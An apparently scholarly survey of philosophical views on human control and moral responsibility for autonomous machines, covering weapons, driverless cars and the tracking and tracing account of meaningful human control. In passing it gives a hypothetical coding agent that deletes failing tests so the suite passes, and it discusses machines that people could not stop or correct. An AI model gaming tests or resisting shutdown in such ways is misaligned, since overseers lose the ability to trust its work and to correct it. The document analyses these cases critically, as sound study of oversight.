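Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He says that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best performance, doesn't rule out errors, so it doesn't settle who is responsible for one. He is right that the statistic doesn't help the stranded executive, but it does show that people can control an overall result without controlling each case. That is usually enough for lifts, but often not for cars and weapons. A company whose cars reliably kill fewer pedestrians than human drivers do has some control over the number of deaths, even though it may have no control over which pedestrians are killed.

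### Sparrow's three suspects

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system recognizes that they are surrendering but has a reason to kill them anyway, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes, so Sparrow asks whom a court should try when a machine does it.

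He thinks the answer determines whether anyone may use such a weapon. He argues that in a just war it must be possible to hold someone responsible for each death, because the least we owe our enemies is to take responsibility for killing them. Accidents sometimes leave nobody responsible, but an army should not adopt a weapon that typically has this effect.

An autonomous weapon's programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle accepts that risk. If the weapon learns from experience, it may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices with blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

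The commanding officer seems a better candidate. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire knows that some shells may land off target, and is responsible for the deaths they cause. Sparrow accepts that this comparison might be close enough if autonomy meant only unpredictability. But armies expect smart weapons to be more reliable than shells, so he thinks autonomy must involve more than unpredictability. The imagined aircraft chooses its own targets, and the officer's orders influence but do not determine its actions. Punishing the officer for those actions becomes less fair as the aircraft makes more of the choices itself.

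The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that only something that can suitably be punished can be responsible, and that punishment has to involve suffering. Destroying the aircraft might satisfy a desire for revenge, but it would count as punishment only if the aircraft could suffer in a way that moved people to sympathy, and if they would owe it something on discovering that it was innocent. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever meet this standard. If one did, it would be a moral person, and people should care about its death in battle as much as a human soldier's, so there would be no point in replacing soldiers with such machines.

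He compares the result with an army of children. Child soldiers make real decisions, so their commanders do not fully control them, but the children are too young to be responsible for what they decide. He writes that "no one is in control" when such an army goes into battle.

Sparrow's argument concerns future machines that act on something like beliefs and values of their own and can revise them. He takes no position on whether any machine will be autonomous in this sense. He says that existing weapons that merely pursue a target raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. His conclusion therefore doesn't extend to a munition that searches for radars under a fixed rule, no matter how little its operator can do after launch.

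Sparrow also leaves unclear what it means for the aircraft to choose. He says the sense in which it "could" attack the wrong target must remain somewhat mysterious, because free will is too large a subject for his paper. Without an account of choice, it is hard to tell an aircraft that chose to bomb the prisoners from one whose training had an undiscovered fault. If a fault caused the bombing, the comparison with artillery would apply after all. In *Lethal Military Robots*, Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018) make the related objection that a robot's initial programming still constrains what it can do, even if it learns. They argue that designers should base those constraints on the laws of war.

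### Releasing something nobody can control

Matthias and Sparrow both infer that people who can't control a machine are not responsible for what it does. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, reject this inference with the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure, loses control of the car and seriously injures a cyclist. Few people would excuse the driver entirely, because someone who knows they may have a seizure takes a risk by driving.

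Lauwaert and Oimann think a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon is in the same position. The commander doesn't know when or where it will kill a civilian, but knows or ought to know that it might. They accept that a gap may remain if nobody could have foreseen the harm. Some accounts of human control require something similar, called tracing, which means that an outcome must lead back to at least one person who understood the system and their own responsibility for it.

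Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers against him. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda and neighbouring countries, had children abducted, armed and sent out to kill. Simpson and Müller have no doubt that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for those killings. They argue that it is negligent to give someone a dangerous tool that they lack the skill or judgement to use, and that it is likewise negligent to deploy a robot that is only nearly competent to fight. They do accept that there can be gaps in responsibility. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger, and on their view nobody was fully responsible if the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. That case differs from Kony's because nobody had armed the boys and sent them into battle.

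They then propose a way to assign blame for robots based on how people assign it for bridges. Engineers build a bridge to a required standard of reliability, which Simpson and Müller call its tolerance level. A bridge might have to carry vehicles of up to five tons. If someone drives a seven-ton truck over it and it collapses, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if a bridge that met a reasonable standard collapses in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame.

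For armed robots, public authorities would set the standard, engineers would build to it and commanders would keep to the conditions it covers. Some robots would still kill civilians without anyone being to blame. Simpson and Müller accept this on two conditions. The robots must pose less risk to the other side's civilians than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. If human soldiers would unjustly kill 300 civilians in a war and robots would kill 200, the robots would meet the first condition. But if better software could feasibly cut the number to 150, an army that kept the old software would fail the second. If it installed the new software and everyone did their job, there might be nobody to blame for the 150 deaths.

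Sparrow requires that someone be answerable for each death, while Simpson and Müller require a fair distribution of risk. Simpson and Müller's position seems more consistent with how people treat bridges and medicines, which also kill a few people without anyone being at fault. Sparrow could reply that an army, unlike a bridge-builder, chooses to kill. That difference is real, but it doesn't obviously justify using soldiers who would kill more civilians than autonomous weapons would.

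Like Johnson's argument, these replies identify someone responsible without giving anyone control over the weapon. Royakkers and Olsthoorn favour a proposal from Champagne and Tonkens that a senior officer accept the blame in advance for whatever a robot does. A court could then punish the officer, but accepting the blame wouldn't help the officer control the robot. So even if Matthias and Sparrow are wrong that losing control excuses people, they may still be right that people lose it.

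Simpson and Müller conjecture that people lose control of a system when it can choose its own goals. Until then, the programmers have set the goals, however complicated the computation. By this test, the learning lift remains under some human control, because it cannot give up the goal of shorter waits.

### Too late to intervene

Even a machine with fixed goals can escape control if people can't keep up with it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of this in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and that people can therefore always interfere with what it does. Programs that played draughts were already learning from records of past games, and after 10 to 20 hours they could beat the people who had programmed them. The programmers had chosen which features of the board the programs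 would consider, but they could not foresee the programs' tactics.

Wiener thought such machines could be understood to some degree, but he worried that people might understand them too late, like a driver who sees a wall but cannot brake in time. He also pointed out that the power to stop a machine is useless without the information needed to know when to stop it. He compared this to ataxia, a condition in which patients have working muscles but can't stand because they can't sense their body's position.

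One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner learns six months too late that the bottles are not selling. At 10,000 bottles a day, the factory will have made about 1.8 million unwanted bottles by then. With weekly sales figures, the owner could have stopped it after about 70,000. The owner can switch the factory off in either case, but has much more control with the weekly figures.

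Wiener concluded that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. He imagined a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. The warning counts against the idea that makers keep control just because they set the goal. But it also implies that a machine nobody can stop might still do what people want if they chose its purpose well enough, though they have little room for error.

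Schwarz (2021), in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, applies Wiener's warning to weapons that keep a person in the loop. Many governments and campaigners want "meaningful human control" over weapons, which is roughly enough control for people to direct a weapon and answer for what it does. Schwarz doubts that this is possible in a morally adequate sense when artificial intelligence selects the targets. One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army project meant to find and engage targets three times faster than crews can by hand. The software lists objects, and a person decides whether to fire.

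She identifies three obstacles. The first is cognitive, because people tend to trust a computer's recommendation without looking for evidence against it, especially when they have little time. The second is a lack of knowledge. Researchers trained a neural network to tell wolves from dogs, but it relied on the background, since the wolves tended to be standing on snow. Someone who saw only its answers might not have noticed. The third is speed, since some defensive weapons finish their task within seconds. Sparrow had raised a similar concern about pilots who rely on a computer to tell them which aircraft are hostile.

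Some of these obstacles are more serious than others. People control many things without knowing how they work, such as a car's brakes, because long experience has shown them to be reliable. The wolf example suggests why this may fail in war, where conditions can differ from those in the software's tests. A tendency to trust computers makes mistakes more likely, but a trained operator with enough time may still be able to overrule the computer. Speed is the hardest obstacle to remove when the weapon is needed for its speed. An army can give an operator more time to check a list of buildings, but not to consider a missile that is seconds away.

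Schwarz still thinks meaningful human control has some use as a legal concept, because it can preserve a minimum of human involvement. But if she is right, a person who approves every attack may have little control over any of them. The loss of control would then extend to many weapons that the Pentagon does not call autonomous.

### Whether there was any control to lose

Edward Lee, an engineer who has written software for 40 years, objects to talk of losing control for a different reason. In *Are We Losing Control?* (2021), he writes, "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He thinks technology develops more by evolution than by design. Engineers introduce variations, but existing tools, users and the surrounding culture largely determine what they can build and what survives. He quotes a French philosopher's remark that the sea, in a sense, designs Brittany's fishing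 boats, because builders copy the boats that come back.

This usefully corrects the idea that a machine simply embodies its makers' intentions. However, Lee is writing about whether society can steer the development of technology, not whether someone can control a particular machine. A skipper can still steer a boat even if the sea designed it. Whatever the history of missiles, an officer who launches one that nobody can recall gives up some control that the pilot of an ordinary bomber keeps.

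Lee's conclusion also depends on a demanding idea of control. He says that people can still nudge technology, as gentle nudges can redirect a supertanker. But a captain who can slowly turn a supertanker onto a chosen course does control it. It would be more accurate to say that nobody ever had full control over technology, and that people can still lose some of the limited control they have.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues cite Lee's claim in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) and treat control as a matter of degree. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Someone can lose it at one level and keep it at another, as when a commander loses control of one munition but still controls the course of the battle. They add that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. In the "flash crash" of 2010, which Schwarz mentions, trading algorithms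 wiped about 600 points off the Dow Jones share index within minutes. Investors lost control of prices, but it would be odd to say that the algorithms gained it.

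## The view that control is responsiveness to human reasons

On the two previous views, control depends on what people do, either before a machine starts or while it is running. Other writers count a machine as under human control if its behaviour depends on people's reasons, so that it would have acted differently if people had had reason to want something different. On this view, a machine can be under human control even when nobody is watching it, and it can have a great deal of operational autonomy without any loss of that control.

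The idea comes from the philosophy of free will, where the puzzle was how people control their own actions.

### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in a 1998 book that people can be responsible for their actions even if every action has causes that go back to before the person was born, which some philosophers deny. They held that such causes do not threaten the kind of control that responsibility requires. Fischer's *The Value of Moral Responsibility* (1999) contrasts this kind, guidance control, with a more demanding kind, regulative control. People have guidance control when they guide their own actions as a free agent does, whether or not they had an alternative. They have regulative control if they really could have done something else.

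Suppose a learner driver turns right because a sign points that way to the station. The car has dual controls, and the instructor has decided to force it right if she tries to go anywhere else, but never touches the wheel. In Fischer's terms, she controls her behaviour because she turns for her own reasons, but she does not have control over it because she could not have turned left.

One of the two conditions for guidance control is that the person acts from a "mechanism", meaning a process of deciding, that is moderately responsive to reasons. As the philosopher Veluwenkamp (2022) summarises it, the process would lead the person to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and act on them in at least some. A dieter who takes a second slice of cake meets this condition if she would have put it down on learning that it contained nuts, to which she is allergic. She ignored her reason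 to diet, but the process that led her to eat could respond to other reasons. Someone with severe agoraphobia may not meet the condition. He sees from his window that a person in the street needs help and knows he could help without serious risk, but he cannot make himself go out.

These imagined circumstances test the process that was actually at work, as dropping a glass would test whether it is brittle. The person need not be able to bring them about. Without interference, the learner's way of deciding would have led her to turn left if the sign had pointed left, so she passes this test even though the instructor had made that turn impossible.

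The other condition is that the mechanism is the person's own. They have to see that their decisions affect the world and that other people may fairly react to them for those effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision, because they chose to rely on chance. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons, but the process that produces the responses belongs to somebody else.

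### From one person to a whole system

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) adapt this theory to machines in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They wanted to give designers a detailed account of meaningful human control, which had remained vague in the debate about weapons.

If human control depended on a special power to act independently of prior causes, handing any decision to a machine would end that control, because the machine has no such power. But if control consists in responding to reasons, a machine might do some of the responding on people's behalf.

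Some philosophers hold that a person's thinking can extend beyond the brain into tools. On this view, a decision to cross town may run through a passenger, a car, its software and the road signs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the people and devices as one decision-making system and apply Fischer and Ravizza's conditions to the whole of it.

Responsiveness to reasons then becomes tracking, a term they take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Imagine a tennis fan who leaves the room near the end of a final. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows last year's final between the same two players. The fan comes back, sees Federer win and switches off. Federer does go on to win this year too, so the fan's belief is true, but the fan would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. The belief doesn't track the result. For a system to track human reasons, two statements have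 to be true of it:

- Had the facts been different in a way that matters to the relevant people's reasons, the system would have behaved differently to match.
- Had the relevant people's reasons been different, the system would have behaved differently to match.

A good record does not establish that a machine responds to human reasons. A driverless car might meet 100 pedestrians crossing the road and stop for 98 of them, all on marked crossings, because it had learned to stop for the painted stripes. It would also stop at an empty crossing, and it would drive on towards the two people crossing elsewhere. Despite its 98% success rate, the car would not be responding to pedestrians at all. The network that told wolves from dogs by the snow behind them had the same fault, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use it as an example too.

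On this view, software that works with probabilities can track human reasons without doing so perfectly. Someone has to set a reasonable threshold for how reliably it must respond, and that threshold may be higher for a care robot than for one in a shop.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn Fischer and Ravizza's condition of ownership into a condition of tracing. Philosophers already trace a single person's responsibility back to an earlier choice, as with a drunk driver who crashes or the driver with epilepsy. The two extend this to chains of people. An airline pilot, for example, should check beforehand that the plane's collision-avoidance system will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. He can't inspect everything himself, so he relies on engineers and mechanics, and if they did their work badly, responsibility for an accident may trace back to them. The designers also have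 a duty to build a system that its users can check.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who can understand its capabilities and possible effects, and who can also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. It fails if the two kinds of understanding belong to different people. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders are answerable for using it, while the commanders accept that they are answerable but overestimate the weapon. This leaves a responsibility gap even if everyone means well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to secure people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent the harm, not just someone to blame afterwards.

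None of this requires the machine to understand a reason. *Meaningful human control* (2021) compares tracking to the mercury in a thermometer, which rises and falls with the room's temperature. Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, argues that machines can't meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions themselves, because responding to reasons and owning a decision belong to a practice in which people justify themselves to one another, and machines can't take part in it. She may be right about machines considered alone. But her argument doesn't refute this account of human control, because tracing places the ownership in people and tracking belongs to the system as a whole.

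### Two self-driving cars

A system can meet the tracking condition without meeting the tracing condition. Suppose a city's driverless taxis stop for pedestrians, obey the traffic laws and change route when a passenger asks. When inspectors vary the facts and the instructions, the driving changes as it should, so the taxis satisfy tracking. But the firm that trained the software has closed and its engineers have scattered. The taxi company can't say what the software is able to do, and its managers believe that the supplier is responsible for any crash, so the taxis fail tracing. Passengers may not notice the problem until the city changes something, say by opening a tram line, and nobody can tell whether the software can handle the change.

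Suppose an engineer knows that her company's car often fails to detect cyclists at dusk. She approves its release anyway, hoping that few cyclists will be out, and accepts that people would rightly blame her for a collision. When the car hits a cyclist, it meets the tracing condition because responsibility traces to her. It fails the tracking condition because neither her wish to spare cyclists nor the cyclist's presence affected what it did.

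The car didn't track the engineer's reasons, because she didn't want the collision, even though she had decided to take the risk. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who wants to make an unlawful attack and does so with a weapon that the commander knows can't obey the laws of war. They hold that the weapon meets both conditions, because it responds to the commander's bad reasons. Meaningful human control is therefore not enough, as they say, for morally good behaviour.

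The engineer's car could pass without being improved if the city gave autonomous vehicles their own lanes. The car would not meet cyclists there, so its weakness would not matter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count such changes to the surroundings as a legitimate way of gaining control, because they treat the roads as part of the system. But this also means that the same car can be under control in one town and not in another.

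### Near and distant reasons

People usually have several reasons for wanting a car to do a particular thing. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose arranging these reasons on a "proximity scale". In the example that Veluwenkamp quotes from them, a car steers right because its driver intends to leave the motorway. She is leaving the motorway to get home, going home to be in bed early, and going to bed early to do well at work. The nearest reasons are simple and usually come just before the action. The more distant ones are general plans, and the laws and values of a society are more distant still. Drivers typically supply the near reasons, and legislators supply some of the distant ones.

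*A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, sorts reasons into four levels: operational, such as steering; tactical, such as overtaking; strategic, such as going home; and moral, such as respecting regulations. If a driver has reason to want a smooth lane change, the car should make one that feels smooth to them.

The scale helps to explain what was wrong in a fatal 2016 crash that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention. A car in its autonomous mode failed to distinguish a large white lorry from the sky and drove into it, killing the driver. The car was responsive to the driver's nearest intentions, since it would have slowed if he had braked in time, but not to his plan of arriving alive. A car that detected his inattention, slowed down and pulled over would have served that plan better while leaving him less to do. More automation can therefore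 mean more human control, if it makes the system responsive to reasons it did not respond to before.

The same split can occur in software. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which applies the account to AI agents, notes that an agent may track near reasons flawlessly and fail to track distant ones. Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to make all the tests pass, and it deletes the tests that were failing. The agent has followed the instruction literally but defeated the purpose of having tests.

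Reasons at different distances can also conflict. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses a simple rule that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer for such conflicts. The system rules out any reason that conflicts with a more distant one, then acts on the nearest reason left. In their example, Lucy wants to drive herself home, and her car lets her. When something blocks the road and she fails to slow down, the car takes over, because her wish to steer now conflicts with her wish to get home safely.

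Their other driver, John, wants to pass the accident without stopping. His car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over and instructs him to get out and help, because the legal duty to rescue is a more distant reason than any of his plans. Lucy would presumably approve of what her car did, but John's car has followed the legislature's reasons against his will, so it is under human control only in the sense that some other human's reasons prevailed. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that a different rule could give individual freedom more weight, and leave that choice to public debate.

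### Whose reasons, and which kind

John's case raises the question of whose reasons count, which the definition of tracking leaves open. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human and relevant. The reasons may belong to an operator, a designer or a lawmaker, so people who agree on the definition may still disagree on whether a given car meets it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car should obey all of society's traffic rules and some of its unwritten conventions, but not one driver's eccentric reading of them.

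Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, doubts that designers can settle in advance what is relevant. They would have to identify every affected person, value and fact, which Kuilman considers highly improbable. Kuilman thinks it is better to let people contest a system throughout its life, so that reasons its designers missed can still change it. That seems right, and it also makes tracking depend partly on institutions, because a car can't respond to the reasons of wheelchair users if nobody who builds it ever hears from them.

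Veluwenkamp finds a different ambiguity, in the word "reason". A motivating reason is what actually moves someone to act, typically a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason to carry it but no normative one. Researchers who apply the tracking condition have mostly written about intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp thinks they should use "reasons" to mean normative reasons.

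His argument relies on what made guidance control plausible. A drug addict regularly acts on motivating reasons, since she wants the drug and believes that taking it will satisfy her, but she can't act on her good reasons to stop. If responding to motivating reasons were enough, she would be in control. So an account of machines that gets its appeal from Fischer and Ravizza should require machines to respond to the reasons people really have, even when people are wrong about them.

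This creates a problem for using tracking to determine who is responsible for what a machine does. Classical utilitarians believe that everyone has the same moral reason, to bring about as much happiness as possible. If they are right, a reason for the operator of a driverless car is equally a reason for its designer, so one can't identify who is responsible by saying that the car tracked the operator's reasons rather than the designer's. Veluwenkamp considers three responses. One could deny that moral reasons are shared in this way, which would rule out many respectable moral theories. One could return to motivating reasons, which do belong to particular people, and find a new justification for the account. Or one could assign responsibility through tracing alone. He finds the last most plausible.

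Veluwenkamp's reading simplifies the question of responsibility, but it fits badly with the ordinary idea of control. Kozlovski imagines a gambling addict who tells a car to drive to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. He has strong normative reasons not to go. A car that refused would be responding to good reasons, and perhaps be a better car, but it would be odd to say that the passenger controlled it. Control concerns the state a person has chosen, and people often choose badly. What people actually want seems to matter more in deciding who controls a machine than Veluwenkamp allows. His reading is more useful for deciding whether the machine is behaving well.

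Kozlovski describes a compromise from other researchers, a "moral operational design domain", which sets explicit moral limits on where and how a system operates. Designers could forbid a car to drive across lawns except in an emergency, and stop it from judging a passenger's choice of destination. The car would then take a gambler to the casino, but would not help someone flatten a neighbour's flower bed. These limits work for cases the designers have thought of.

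### When reasons do not settle the matter

Tracking seems to assume that the relevant reasons, once weighed, point to one action. Kozlovski argues that they often don't. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone must choose between becoming a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career is better, but they aren't equally good either. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary in law should settle the choice, but for most people it wouldn't. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and thinks it is common.

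Kozlovski illustrates the problem with a mutiny. Soldiers rebel over unpaid wages and bad conditions, and their commander has to decide how to respond. Historically, responses have ranged from negotiation to executions. Kozlovski thinks it would be absurd for software to give each consideration a number and calculate an answer. More data or computing power would not help, because there may be several defensible responses and no fact about which is best. Limiting the system to normative reasons doesn't remove the difficulty, since those are often the reasons that fail to settle a choice. A proximity scale doesn't remove it either, without a common unit for measuring justice against expedience.

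Tracing also becomes harder. Suppose a system recommends giving a donated organ to patient A when the reasons for giving it to patient B are about as good. The doctor who follows the recommendation has to be able to explain it. If the system reports only that A is younger, she has a reason for choosing A but no explanation of why it should outweigh all the reasons for choosing B. She can confirm that the recommendation did not rest on anything disgraceful, but she did not make the judgement that favoured A and may not know who did.

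One reply is to weaken the tracking condition. A system could pass if it always chose one of the defensible options and stopped choosing an option once the reasons ruled it out. That would still exclude many actions, such as shooting the mutineers over a minor complaint. But people's reasons would then only narrow the system's options, and something else, perhaps an accident of training, would determine which one it chose.

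Another reply is to hand such choices back to people. Kozlovski notes a proposal that AI systems should give no recommendation in these cases, and warns that such systems would be of little use if the cases are common. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks a person can resolve such a choice by committing to one option, which gives them a new reason to prefer it. A hospital could do something similar by deciding publicly how much age should count. Doctors could then answer families who asked about a decision, and the hospital would have made the value judgement itself. This seems workable for slow decisions with high stakes. A car in traffic can't wait for a person to decide, but few of its underdetermined choices matter much, such as which of two similar streets to take.

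### Turning the conditions into requirements

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven meant their conditions to guide design. They distinguish the design of the machine, of its surroundings and of the institutions around it, including training and licences for the machine's users. Engineers have since tried to make the conditions specific enough to design for and test.

*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (2025) turns tracking into a score. Software that plans a car's movements produces several possible paths, and the method rates each by how well it serves the reasons of the people involved, with adjustable weights for their priorities. Suppose a car is behind a slow cyclist on a road whose centre line it may not cross. With made-up scores out of ten, the choice might look like this:

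| Path | Driver's time | Cyclist's safety | Traffic law | Average, equal weights | Average, law counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 2 | 7 | 10 | 6.3 | 7.25 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 9 | 1 | 9 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Cross the line and pass wide | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

With equal weights the car crosses the line, but if the law counts double it stays behind the cyclist. Squeezing past nearly wins in the last column even though it serves the cyclist terribly. The method includes a balance function to discourage paths that leave someone out. The scores make the trade-off visible, which helps because a regulator can inspect a weight and object to it. They also put safety, time and legality on one scale, which Kozlovski warned about. Whoever sets the weights has much of the control over how the car treats cyclists.

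Some newer driving systems use a single large model that takes in images and text and produces a decision, with no intermediate steps that engineers can compare with people's reasons. *CARE-Drive* (2026) therefore tests whether such models' decisions respond systematically to explicit human reasons. This is close to the counterfactual definition of tracking, although a model that responds to a stated reason in a test may not respond to it when nobody states it.

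Tracking also depends on sensors. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on teams of people and robot swarms in emergencies, links tracking to two design steps: deciding which moral reasons are relevant, and including sensors for the relevant facts. A swarm that should reach injured people first has to be able to detect injuries. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, similarly argues that tracking in cars has to work in every component, from perception and prediction to the final control of the vehicle. If the camera misses a cyclist, the planner can't protect that cyclist, however good its weights are.

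*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) draws nine principles from work on weapons, cars and healthcare, and arranges them in a framework for any autonomous technology. The framework maps who can influence the machine, from its user to designers, regulators and society, and how each can improve it. A manufacturer may update the software or a regulator may change a rule, while the user and sometimes the machine learn from experience. Tracing fits this framework well, since engineers can draw the chain of people and check what each of them knows. Calvert concedes that tracking is harder to capture, because someone still has to define and validate the relevant reasons for each system.

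Kuilman argues that tracing can't rest only on who caused an outcome and who knew what, because designers face risks that nobody has yet thought of. It also needs norms for who *ought* to answer for those risks. Otherwise a company might escape responsibility for a misuse that its product encouraged, on the grounds that it never forced anyone to misuse it.

Researchers have also begun to ask users directly. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares drivers' sense of control with measures of their behaviour in a simulator. For AI agents that prepare changes to working software, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests asking people in interviews, for example, when they believe a change requires human approval. If the developers think every change requires approval but the agent's settings allow some without it, the organisation has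 found a tracking failure before it causes an accident.

### A machine that nobody can stop

Suppose a machine does everything people want, but nobody can switch it off. Someone who equates control with the power to intervene will say it is out of control. If control is responsiveness to human reasons, whether the machine is under control depends on why it does what people want.

A machine may do what people want only by coincidence. If a thermostat's dial is stuck at 20°C and the boiler has no switch, an occupant who likes 20°C will be content. But she would still have got 20°C if she had preferred 17°C, so the thermostat fits her wishes without tracking them. A powerful machine with fixed goals would fail in the same way, however good the goals were, as soon as people had reason to change them.

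A machine that tracked people's wishes would adjust when they changed their minds and shut down if they wanted it to, because wanting it to stop is itself a reason. On this reading, people could always stop a machine that tracked their reasons perfectly, even if it had no off button. On Veluwenkamp's reading, they might not be able to. If they wanted to shut it down because of a mistaken fear, they would have no normative reason to do so, and it could carry on against the wishes of everyone it served. People would not be controlling such a machine, even if it were wise.

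Fischer's distinction suggests a way to argue that people can control a machine they could not stop. The learner driver guided her car round the corner although the instructor would have prevented any other turn. In the same way, people's reasons might guide a machine today even if something would block any attempt to stop it. That may be enough to make them responsible for what it does today. But it is much less reassuring as an account of control, because people most need the power to stop a machine when they change their minds, and that is when they would be blocked.

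People also have to know that a machine is tracking their reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive, but tests can cover only some of the circumstances it will meet. The car that stopped for painted stripes had a good record until someone crossed elsewhere. A means of intervening can work even when the testers were wrong about the machine. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore counts someone as having control only if they have an effective way to intervene. Calvert adds backup safeguards to the framework, noting that the original theory had no place for them. In Nyholm's terms, people who depend entirely on a machine staying responsive have control that is not very robust, since they would lose it as soon as the machine failed.

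## Whether a machine designed by others controls anything itself

Whether an autonomous machine controls anything itself is still an open question. A thermostat arguably controls a room's temperature, but a person chose the temperature it maintains.

Philosophers disagree about how much it matters that a machine was designed by others. Some hold that the machine follows its designers' rules and controls nothing, so calling it autonomous is a figure of speech. Others think it has a lesser kind of control, over how it pursues the goals people gave it. One can also argue that a designed machine could govern itself as fully as a person does, because people did not choose what formed them either.

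Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock whenever its battery falls to 20% and goes out again at 80%. The manufacturer chose those figures, and the owner wanted clean floors, but nobody decided that the robot would turn back from behind the sofa at ten past two. People who say the robot controls its battery charge mean that it keeps the charge in that range while nobody else is doing so, whereas those who deny it mean that the range doesn't matter to the robot and that it could not have picked another.

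### Following somebody else's laws

The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law". It first described states that made their own laws, and Immanuel Kant later applied it to persons. Gransche, in *Normgiving Technology?*, argues that engineers now apply it to machines as a metaphor. An autonomous person both makes the law and obeys it, whereas a machine only obeys, because its designers' specifications govern what it does. Philosophers call this "heteronomy", or being subject to the laws of others.

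Gransche's test for autonomy is whether a machine can reject a rule. A person can accept that a rule is valid and that everyone should follow it, yet decide not to follow it today. A car with this kind of autonomy might refuse to go to Munich because it would prefer to sit and rev its engine, and nobody would want such a car. Gransche thinks learning makes no difference, because a machine that revises its own criteria does so using further criteria that people supplied. A machine also has no problems of its own to solve, since it does not prefer one state of the world to another.

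Developers train chatbots to decline some requests, so a chatbot that declines one of these is following somebody's rule, even if it may look like an exception. If a chatbot disobeyed its developers as well as its user, Gransche could still ask whether it had rejected their rule or merely failed to learn it, and its behaviour might not show which.

Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, reach a similar conclusion by classifying tools according to where the energy, routine movements and aims of a technical action come from. With a hand axe, all three come from a person's body. An excavator supplies its own energy and some of the routine movements, and a social robot also takes over some of the problem-solving. They classify all of these as tools and reserve full autonomy for a hypothetical machine that they regard as science fiction. They also warn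 against treating operational autonomy as moral autonomy.

One of Funk and Coeckelbergh's examples is harder to call a tool than a hammer is. A social robot detects that its user keeps forgetting his door key and, without being asked, starts games that exercise his memory. They call this "technical semi-autonomy" because the robot sets some of its own aims while people monitor it.

These arguments are convincing about moral autonomy, but they do not show that a machine controls nothing. Gransche distinguishes choosing purposes, which people cannot delegate to a machine, from choosing a strategy and choosing means, which they can. An autopilot that keeps to a fixed route chooses only the means, while one that picks the best route also chooses the strategy, although Gransche insists that "choosing" is a metaphor in both cases. He describes control over strategy as an achievement either of the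 system or of its designers acting through it. So a machine's control may be real even if its autonomy is only a metaphor. For example, the vacuum cleaner cannot reject the goal of clean floors, but it keeps its battery charged in rooms that its designers never saw.

### Control under supervision

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders use much less demanding criteria than Kant in a 2004 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. They ask whether a machine and its surroundings act on each other (interactivity), whether it can change its state without an outside prompt (autonomy), and whether experience can change the rules it operates by (adaptability). An ordinary thermostat is only interactive. One with a timer is also autonomous, and one that learns the household's habits meets all three criteria.

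Whether a machine meets Floridi and Sanders's criteria for agency depends on the level of abstraction, or how much detail the observer leaves out. An engineer may describe a learning thermostat by its circuits, while the family says that it expects them home at six. If a machine meets the criteria at a suitable level and its actions can do good or harm, Floridi and Sanders count it as a moral agent that is accountable but not responsible. They compare such a machine to a search-and-rescue dog. People don't hold the dog morally responsible, but they can correct it, just as they can modify or delete a program.

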